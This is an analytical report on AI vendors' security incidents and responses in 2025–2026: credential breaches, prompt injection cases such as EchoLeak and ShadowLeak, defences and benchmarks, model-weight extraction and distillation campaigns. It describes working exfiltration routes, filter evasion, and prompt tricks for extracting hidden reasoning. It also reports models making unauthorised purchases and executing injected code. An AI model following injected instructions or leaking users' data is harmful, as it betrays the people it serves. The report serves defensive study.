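Early reports of the Uber theft put the number of people affected much lower than later reports did. On 14 November, EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) put it at 7,870 or more, the sum of the figures then available from three states: South Carolina (3,430), Massachusetts (2,567) and Rhode Island (1,873). Illinois's figure was still pending, and California had not disclosed one.

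Uber notified 149,346 people nationwide. Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, traces this number to Uber's filing with Oregon's attorney general. Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026) gives the same total and adds that 2,999 of those people live in Iowa. The count of 7,870 is compatible with this total because it was a partial sum, covering about 5% of the people notified.

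Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports that Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver affected by the breach, filed a proposed class action in California on 17 November. He is suing only Fireworks, alleging that it was responsible for controlling access to the storage and failed to protect it properly. No court has tested these allegations yet, and the fact that Uber built the storage may complicate them. If the claim succeeds, Fireworks would have to pay for some of the harm to people who never chose to deal with it.

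### Stolen keys at Braintrust, Vercel and LiteLLM

Three other incidents in 2026 also involved keys that customers had stored with a third party. Braintrust, whose software helps companies test and monitor their AI systems, stores the API keys that its customers use to reach AI models. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that an intruder got into one of Braintrust's cloud accounts and probably gained access to those keys. Braintrust discovered the intrusion on 4 May and emailed its customers the next day. It confirmed harm to one customer, and three more reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage.

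Braintrust advised every customer with a stored key to replace it, long before it knew which keys the intruder had taken. This made work for many customers who may have been in no danger, but replacing a key is usually a small job, and a thief with a working key can run up a large bill in a day. When keys are stolen, warning everyone early is probably better than warning only the affected customers a few weeks later.

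The break-in at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, began with an AI product that an employee used at work. According to Vercel (2026), an attacker had compromised Context.ai, the small company behind the product, and used that access to take over the employee's Google account in April. The attacker then reached Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables that the customers had not marked as "sensitive", a setting that prevented anyone from reading a variable back later.

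LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers use many companies' models through one interface, so it handles a lot of keys. In March attackers uploaded malicious versions to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. These versions collected keys and passwords from the computers that installed them. PyPI withdrew them within hours, which stopped new infections, but anyone who had already installed one had to treat every key on the machine as stolen.

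### How deep the responses went

Every company contained its leak, usually by switching something off. Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks the day it heard about the breach. Notion turned off Insights and stopped running models through Fireworks. Cursor moved all its own model traffic to other providers and took its extension marketplace offline while it checked the remaining extensions. Fireworks temporarily switched off the feature that let customers upload and download datasets for some jobs.

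Fireworks is a private company, so the lost business may have put more pressure on it than any share price could. Notion and Cursor could leave within days partly because other hosts can also run open-weight models. But they are only two of more than 10,000 customers, and investors did not seem to be losing interest. Claims Journal reported in November that Fireworks, last valued at $17.5 billion in July, was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. Those talks may have begun before the breaches, so they are weak evidence of how investors reacted.

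Vendors mostly responded by replacing credentials. Uber deleted or changed its affected credentials. Cursor replaced every exposed credential it found and then, as a precaution, all the others in use on its internal systems. It also asked outside services to cancel keys belonging to its customers. Replacing a credential works well against a thief who has the old one, but a new credential that grants the same access and is stored in the same place will be just as useful to the next thief.

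Lasting changes were rarer. In the clearest example, Vercel introduced stronger defaults for environment variables and a page where a team can review all its variables together. Vercel reported shipping product changes on 20 April, the day after its first public notice, but did not close the incident until 16 October. Better defaults protect even customers who never read a security bulletin, though they do less for old variables that nobody goes back to mark as sensitive.

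Cursor made two changes that should outlast the incident. It began scanning all its code repositories, and other internal data, for stray secrets. It also tightened network restrictions across its service providers where possible, so that a stolen credential would not work from an unexpected location.

The network restrictions address the weakness that defeated Uber's monitoring. Uber's alerts for unauthorised access to the licence data did not go off because the intruder used valid credentials. A key that works only from the supplier's own network would be useless to a thief outside it. A thief who broke into the supplier's machines could still use the key from there, as the intruder in Fireworks' second breach might have been able to do.

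Fireworks' own changes fall between one-off repairs and lasting changes. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the November bulletin, says that Fireworks revoked and replaced affected credentials, withdrew unnecessary high-level privileges, isolated infected systems and tightened access to stored data. It also moved some training jobs to a separate environment with extra network and storage protection. Withdrawing privileges could have a lasting effect, because an intruder with a stolen account would then reach less. But privileges tend to return gradually as staff ask for exceptions, so a later check is needed to see whether the change lasted. Fireworks also reported these measures itself, while the investigation was still under way.

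No customer has publicly said that it is permanently sending less data to suppliers. Cursor cut off Fireworks' access to its datasets, but did not say it would stop storing agents' traces or sharing them with another company. Notion promised to raise its standard for protecting data, but gave no details. These promises are about as hard to check as those OpenAI made after the Mixpanel breach.

### How much of this was specific to AI

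Nearly all of these responses were ordinary credential hygiene. Companies were replacing stolen keys, trimming privileges, separating networks and scanning code for passwords long before language models existed. Moving Fireworks' training jobs was also conventional isolation, applied to an AI workload. These responses were reasonable because stealing the licences didn't require tricking a model.

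A security control can use AI without being specific to AI systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. Those tools could do the same job for a company with no models to protect.

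AI services pose a specific risk because of the kind of data they accumulate. A coding agent may read configuration files and command output, both of which can contain passwords. If the vendor saves a trace of the session for training, it may save the passwords too. Chat users also paste in keys when asking why something doesn't work. Notion therefore told affected customers to replace any credentials they had typed into its assistant.

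The natural AI-specific control is to remove secrets from traces and chats before storing them. Cursor apparently already did some of this, since it described the exposed credentials as ones that had not been redacted. Fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed, but the credentials left unredacted were still enough for the attacker to get into Cursor's internal tools.

Better redaction helps, but even a small error rate can leave many secrets in a large store of text. If a vendor's traces contain 100,000 working keys and its filter removes 99.9% of them, 100 remain, and an attacker may need only one. Making keys expire sooner would reduce the risk from those the filter misses. Most of the traces in Cursor's bucket dated from 2025, so a key in them that expired after a day would have been useless by the time anyone stole the traces.

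## How vendors respond to prompt injection

After a prompt injection, vendors close the route the attack took and add defences that make the next attack less likely to work. They have no equivalent of replacing a stolen key, because the model still reads instructions and untrusted text together, and the next page, email or file can carry another attempt. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns against expecting to solve the problem and move on.

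### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone an email. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read the emails and files its user can. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

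The attacker emails an employee of the target company. Microsoft had a filter for emails containing instructions to Copilot, but it let this email through because the text read like an ordinary request to a colleague. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot fetches whatever looks relevant, including the attacker's email, and adds it to the model's input. The model follows the email's instructions, picking out sensitive details from the other material and writing them into the web address of an image in its answer, without mentioning the email.

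A web address can carry data out because whoever runs the server sees the full address of each request. Microsoft's software removed ordinary outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The link that got through pointed to an image, which the employee's browser tried to load automatically. Copilot could load images only from an approved list of domains, which should have stopped the request. But a Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch any address passed to it, so the request reached the attacker's server with the data in it. The employee clicked nothing and would have seen, at most, a broken image.

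Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in January. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and finished them in May on its own servers, so customers did not have to install or change anything. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw against customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral describe the patches as emergency ones, which is hard to reconcile with their own timeline of about four months.

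*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and put data from the inbox into a link, but the user had to click the link. The fix stopped that version of the attack, but less than a year later Aim found another that needed no click.

Reddy and Gujral report two changes after EchoLeak. The first was a repair, in which Copilot began removing embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. That could be a lasting change, because it keeps the attacker's text out of the model's input however it is worded. But a company has to choose the option, and its assistant then ignores emails from the company's own clients.

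Simon Willison had already seen versions of this attack in a dozen products. His *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* calls the combination behind them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Most vendors have targeted the third, since the other two are usually why people bought the product. Amazon, for example, addressed a similar flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying any links.

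Blocking one route for stealing data leaves other routes open. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, used the agent's own web browsing to send data out, so it didn't need an image or a link in the answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an email with hidden instructions for the agent to search the user's inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a customer monitoring its own network and computers could miss it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

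### Making the model harder to fool

The most direct defence is to train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to write injections, then trains its models to resist them while still finishing the user's task. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini in much the same way and reported that this did not significantly affect its performance on normal tasks.

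It works less well against an attacker who adapts. SecurityWeek describes a Google DeepMind test in which the attacking program generated many candidate injections, discarded the failures and developed the promising ones. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Those models are now old, but tests of much newer ones also show a large improvement, and attacks still often succeed.

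Vendors also put filters around the model, as Microsoft did in Copilot. Anthropic runs what it calls probes, which inspect the results of an agent's searches and commands before the model acts on them. OpenAI notes that when it discovers a new attack, it can update its monitors faster than it can retrain a model.

Filters for prompt injection raise false alarms. When Google searched the web for typical injection phrases, most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. An assistant with a crude filter might refuse to summarise the articles that a security team needs to read. A looser filter lets more attacks through, and EchoLeak shows how easily an attack written in polite business English can pass for an ordinary message.

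### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Other defences are designed for cases where the model follows the wrong instructions. The narrowest is blocking automatic links and images. Google cleans up the formatting of Gemini's answers and removes suspicious web addresses. Users lose some pictures and clickable sources, and a selective filter can miss an unusual format, as Microsoft's did. Amazon's less selective rule avoids that gap but also removes useful links.

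Requiring user approval guards against more kinds of harm. An agent that must ask before it buys something or sends an email can't do either without the user knowing. But the requests interrupt users, who are likely to approve them carelessly given how often they fail to notice that someone has manipulated their agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the company's models caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in workplace tasks full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol when it had to ask for approval cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data did not fall. These tests measured the models' own mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about whether asking for approval protects against prompt injection.

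Since mid-August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has started in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, requests for the user's approval are replaced by a classifier, a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous. This avoids the risk of a bored user clicking "yes" without checking, but an attacker can try to fool the classifier as well as the agent.

Sandboxing confines an agent to an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. It can stop a hijacked coding agent from deleting the user's documents, but it also blocks any outside files and services the agent legitimately needs until someone grants access. A sandbox does little to prevent harm done through an account the agent is supposed to use. For example, if an injected email tells a letting agency's assistant to send out bank details, the assistant can do so using only the agency's own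 mail account.

Narrow permissions give an agent only the access its task requires. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has a logged-out mode, so an agent comparing hotels need not be logged in to the user's bank or email, though it also can't book the hotel in that mode. Jobs that combine private data with strangers' text are harder to secure. The letting agency bought its assistant to read emails from strangers with access to the tenants' files, and permissions narrow enough to remove the risk would also prevent it from doing that job.

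CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, lets untrusted text supply information but not choose actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before every action.

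Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to find the boiler engineer's phone number in that morning's email and send it to the tenant in Flat 3. Before anything opens the email, the first model writes the plan: find the email, extract a phone number, and send it to that tenant. If an attacker has hidden instructions in the email, the second model may return the wrong number, but it cannot add a step that fetches bank details or change who receives the message.

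This is the strongest of the defences because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it makes the agent less flexible. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The approach suits jobs whose steps are clear in advance, and struggles with a request like "do whatever the landlord asks in this email", where the untrusted text has to determine the plan. It also doesn't stop a hostile document from distorting the summary the agent writes of it. Somebody also has to write the security rules, which would be a lot of work for a general-purpose office assistant.

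### What the latest tests found

OpenAI and Anthropic both published results in September 2026 from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan collected injections that had worked in its contests and selected those that transferred well between models. The benchmark estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in 15 attempts at a task. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 1.0% for that model, 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

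The gap between 1.0% and 8.5% is large, but the test conditions differed. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic switched off its protections against prompt injection but kept classifiers that passed suspicious requests to an older Claude model in 23% of the runs. The two sets of attacks also differed slightly in size.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's more recent Gemini 4 Carbon. The claim reflects well on Google's model and also promotes PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in finding attacks that others miss.

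A model's score on these tests can change a lot without any change to the model. The Decoder reported Anthropic's original result for Claude Opus 5 as 2.0% within 15 attempts. The later system card lists 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began counting answers from the fallback models.

Anthropic's tests of coding agents show the effect of a better attacker even more clearly. Gray Swan trained an attacking AI called Shade on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later made a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the results for models with extended reasoning switched on.

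| Model | Attempts that succeeded, older attacker | Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes on | Scenarios with at least one success, stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

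Opus 5 has the worst result of the four models against the stronger attacker, though a buyer who saw only the first column would have thought it quite safe and preferred it to Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls the test with the stronger attacker highly permissive. That is fair, because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, and a real attacker rarely knows the target so well. Anthropic still plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on, even though it makes every model look worse.

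In the same test, a safeguard against misuse by customers probably made those customers easier to attack. A classifier sends requests that look like attempts to get help with hacking to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test, and every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 came from an answer that Opus 4.8 had written. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those may have been easier to resist because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking.

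Anthropic also reported that none of 1,100 attack attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in auto mode. Its red team had developed those attacks against an older model, so the result is weaker evidence of how well Fable 5.1 resists new attacks written for it.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the independent tester wunderwuzzi (2026) examined a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 72 injection scenarios succeeded in ten runs each. wunderwuzzi then built an attack specifically for Claude Code. When asked to summarise a website, Claude Code ran the attacker's code in 60–80% of a small number of trials.

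The two results are compatible. If the 720 trials were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4% (three divided by the number of trials). Ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, so the real limit is somewhat higher. More importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can use a different one. wunderwuzzi advises running the agent in an isolated environment and watching what it does, even with auto mode on.

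### Many small chances

An attacker needs only one success, so a low success rate per attempt protects less when the attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The attacker therefore has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At the remaining 0.21% success rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce that chance to about 39%.

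Repeated attempts help an attacker a great deal, but less than the formula implies, because real attempts aren't independent. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards when the model was operating a computer's screen. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have had an 86% chance of success after ten tries and near certainty long before 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Attacks evidently failed every time on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others.

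If an attacker sends an email to 1,000 inboxes read by AI assistants and it has a 1% chance of working on each, the attacker can expect ten successes on average, even if the outcomes aren't independent. The successes may be clustered, for example if the email works on every assistant running one version of one model. A vendor can respond by looking for the same text across many accounts, which a single customer cannot do. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A low success rate therefore gives more protection when someone is counting the failures and blocking the sender.

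### From report to repair

Vendors learned of most known injection flaws through private reports from researchers, and many reward such reports through bug bounties. Besides prompting a fix, a good report can help vendors detect attacks on other users. Google, for instance, says that work with researchers in its AI bounty programme has contributed to the classifiers that protect Gemini.

If the vendor accepts that a reported flaw is a vulnerability, the flaw may get a CVE number. CVE numbers let security teams confirm that they are discussing the same flaw and, for ordinary software, help customers check whether they have installed the patch. Customers had no patch to install for EchoLeak, so its CVE number mainly served as a public record that the flaw had existed.

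The severity scores for EchoLeak were less helpful. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Under both assessments, an outsider could use the flaw over the network to obtain information, without an account or any action by the user. A company that treats only critical flaws as emergencies would have treated EchoLeak as one under Microsoft's score but not under the database's.

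Vendors decline to treat some reports as vulnerabilities because they regard the behaviour as expected. In January 2026 the news site BleepingComputer reported a dispute between Microsoft and John Russell, a security engineer who had reported several weaknesses in Copilot, including injections that made it reveal its system prompt. Microsoft decided that they fell outside its published criteria for vulnerabilities. It said those criteria exclude, for example, cases where no security boundary is crossed or where the effects stay within the requesting user's environment. Russell objected that a competing assistant had refused the same tricks.

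Microsoft's point is reasonable, because people can get a language model to behave oddly in endless ways, and a vendor that treated each new wording as a separate vulnerability would never finish. The harm is usually small if users only see the hidden instructions of a product they already use. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its bounty programme, which pays researchers for injections if they show a realistic attack path that could expose users' data.

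But Russell's comparison matters too, because a weakness that one vendor has reduced is not simply an unavoidable property of language models. A test based on leaked data also overlooks harm that needs no leak. SC Media's *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say* describes how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer manipulated Gemini's output through instructions in documents and emails. A false summary can send an employee to a fraudulent website without any data leaving the company. If bounties pay only for leaks, researchers have less reason to look for such cases.

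The dispute also affects what customers learn. Once a vendor classes a behaviour as expected, it may not issue a CVE number or announce a repair date, leaving customers to discover the limitation themselves. The vendor could still publish a plain warning without calling the behaviour a vulnerability, so that customers could decide which documents to keep away from the assistant.

### Attacks on the open web

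In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to a significant extent. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched for such attacks in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2–3 billion web pages a month, mostly from English-language sites. A program first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Gemini then judged whether the text was part of the page's normal content or suspiciously out of place, and people reviewed what remained.

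Much of what they found was fairly innocent. Some site owners had hidden jokes in their pages, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Some owners tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts site owners and ordinary contributors, as well as adversaries, among those who can plant instructions in web pages.

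Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data. It also found several pages with commands for AI assistants to delete their users' files, but thought these commands were unlikely to work. Most of the malicious pages looked like individual experiments or pranks, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

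The 32% increase is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the number of pages behind it. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would give the same percentage as a rise from 25,000 to 33,000. The method also favours clumsy attacks, because it detected only pages containing a familiar phrase. EchoLeak's email succeeded by avoiding such phrases, and the study would not have covered it anyway because the archive contains neither private email nor most social media. The study is good evidence that the public web was not yet full of competent injections in early 2026, but it provides very little evidence about targeted attacks on companies.

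### What made vendors act

In the cases with a public history, researchers demonstrated the attacks before vendors fixed the flaws, and nobody reported any victims. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers when it fixed EchoLeak, and the account of ShadowLeak mentions no victims either. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that an email or calendar invitation could make Gemini switch on appliances in someone's home or record the person on video. Google then introduced dedicated protections, and the researchers lowered their risk estimate to between very low and medium.

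Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first real-world case of its kind. The attack worked on a product in everyday use, but researchers carried it out, and Microsoft knew of no stolen customer data. These vendors were acting before any known loss, unlike the breached companies in the studies of ordinary attacks.

One likely reason vendors act is that publication gives them a deadline. Once researchers have shown a vendor a flaw and set a publication date, the vendor can expect bad headlines and copycat attacks if it does nothing. The reports also keep coming. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) covered four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026, and traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

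Demonstrations have led vendors to make some lasting changes as well as repairs. Vendors now routinely train new models against automated attackers, and Anthropic runs its probes in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, whether or not the user has turned on auto mode. The results from the stronger version of Shade show that these measures will need constant updating.

Real attacks may have played a larger part than the public record suggests. EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to mention the email, and ShadowLeak's request for the attacker's page never passed through the customer's network, so a victim of either might have had no evidence to report. The vendor's logs would be the best place to look for such thefts, but outsiders cannot examine them.

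## How vendors respond to model theft

Once someone copies a model's weights, the owner cannot take the copy back, so vendors guard the machines that hold the weights. A distiller gets only an imitation, built from answers collected through the vendor's own interface, where the vendor can monitor and refuse requests. An LLMjacker gets no copy, only use of the model until somebody cancels the stolen key. Vendors therefore fight distillation and LLMjacking by monitoring accounts and traffic.

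### Reading a model's width from its answers

A vendor's interface can also reveal exact facts about the model behind it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues copied the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using the access any paying customer had.

A model chooses the next fragment of text, or token, by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Its last layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's width. One LLaMA model, for example, turns 8,192 internal numbers into 32,000 scores.

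In a tiny model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, each answer is a list of five scores, and every such list is a mixture of the same two fixed lists. The first two answers will usually not be multiples of each other, and every later answer can then be calculated from them. An attacker who notices that answers after the second add nothing new knows that the width is two. To find the width, the attacker stacks the answers into a matrix and computes its rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be calculated from the others.

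With an open model of width 2,048, the count stopped rising at 2,048 no matter how many more questions the team asked. Rounding errors blur the pattern slightly, so the team looked for a sharp drop in how much each new answer added. The same calculation yields the layer itself, up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens, for example to discourage a chatbot from using a word. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. They then subtracted the bias to find how each token scored relative to the reference, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the results. Copying the last layer of two GPT-3.5 models would have cost an estimated $2,000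 and $8,000, but the team recovered only the models' widths, which OpenAI asked them not to publish.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues compare these changes to their own suggestions but don't describe them exactly. Their suggestions included removing the bias setting, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Refusing the combination would only make the attack about ten times more expensive, because a slower version works without log-probabilities. As with EchoLeak, the vendors responded to a demonstration rather than a known loss, and their changes also restricted honest customers who used these settings.

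The attack has not led to a way to steal whole models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists thefts of other isolated parts, such as the rule a model uses to pick its next token, and then studies the theory on far simpler models. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer, which holds about 0.4% of the weights in the largest LLaMA model they tested. They also asked whether the attack was more dangerous than distillation, which has turned out to be much more useful to competitors who want a model's abilities.

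### What distillers collect

A developer distilling a stronger model can train its own model on the stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the attempts of the model being trained and use the grades as rewards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, says the result of distillation depends partly on how many answers the developer can obtain and how much computing power it has.

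The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because a bare answer to a hard problem teaches a student model little about how to solve the next one. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries in 2025, and Anthropic normally shows summaries too. Without the full reasoning, developers have a harder time seeing why an application went wrong.

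Keeping Claude's reasoning off the screen did not fully hide it. Claude needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, so Anthropic's interface sends the customer a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's servers use to retrieve the reasoning. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes how Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning. DeepSeek did the same.

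Other distillers relied on how they worded their prompts. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, quotes a prompt that posed as a translation job and asked for the model's working memory in Japanese, written only in katakana. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Adaptive attackers have the same advantage in prompt injection, since they can try many variants and keep the ones that work.

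### The reported scale

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. An exchange here is one request and its response.

| Company | Disclosed February 2026 | Disclosed September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | |

DeepSeek's figure grew about eightyfold, but some of the growth may come from better detection. The later totals may also include ordinary customers' requests, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had been forwarding some of their users' requests to Claude, showing the users Claude's answers and saving exchanges for training. Those users did not know that Anthropic was receiving their text, which in some cases contained live passwords and surveillance records.

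OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation since early 2025. Google's threat researchers reported in February 2026 that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning. That is far fewer than Alibaba's total, but the companies count differently, so the gap is weak evidence of whose model distillers prefer.

### Telling a copyist from a busy customer

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A coding agent working all day for one honest programmer could send as many. Moonshot's forwarding was even less conspicuous. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which is less than many office workers send to a chatbot.

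Distillation is hard to detect from the content of a single request. Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which many real analysts might also ask. The pattern appears only when tens of thousands of near-copies arrive through hundreds of accounts. So Anthropic looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching network addresses and traffic that rises and falls together. It detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

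Proxy services make these links harder to detect by reselling access through large pools of fake accounts and mixing distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and soon replaced each one that was banned.

Some honest customers also look suspicious. A university group running a large benchmark rapidly sends thousands of similar prompts and wants full reasoning for every one. A vendor has to know who such users are to distinguish them from distillers. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID for access to some advanced models. An identity check makes each new account more expensive, though a proxy service can still pay real people to pass it.

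Usage limits work best against a distiller with few accounts. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) advise vendors to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use and for subscriptions with far more usage than their price would suggest. They also want vendors to share information, since distillers spread their requests over several companies.

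The agencies' remaining recommendation is more troubling. They say vendors should subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the harvested data is less useful. This could work well against a distiller who trains on millions of answers without reading them, although the agencies add that distillers already test for such tampering. But a customer whom the vendor wrongly suspects would also get worse answers and would not know to complain, whereas a refusal would at least give them something to appeal.

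### A cut of 90 to 99 percent

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives the equivalent figure of 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

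A 99% reduction in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left about 1.5 million, while a 90% reduction would have left about 15 million, nearly as many as the total from the three campaigns that alarmed Anthropic in February. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured harvested data, not exchanges. Still, the number remaining matters because Anthropic's own research found that distillation could bring large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

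A vendor also can't count extraction it doesn't recognise. If a distiller found a method that Anthropic's systems missed, the measured total would fall and the defence would appear to be working better. The announcement is good evidence that the known methods now fail much more often. If distillers are getting less overall, that will show up later, if at all, in the quality of their models.

杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1% and has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. The effect of a 0.1% rate depends on how common distillation is. If one request in every thousand came from a distiller and the system caught them all, it would flag about as many legitimate requests as distillation requests. 杨 does not say whether Anthropic's figure refers to requests or accounts, which matters because a wrongful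 ban is much more disruptive than one blocked answer.

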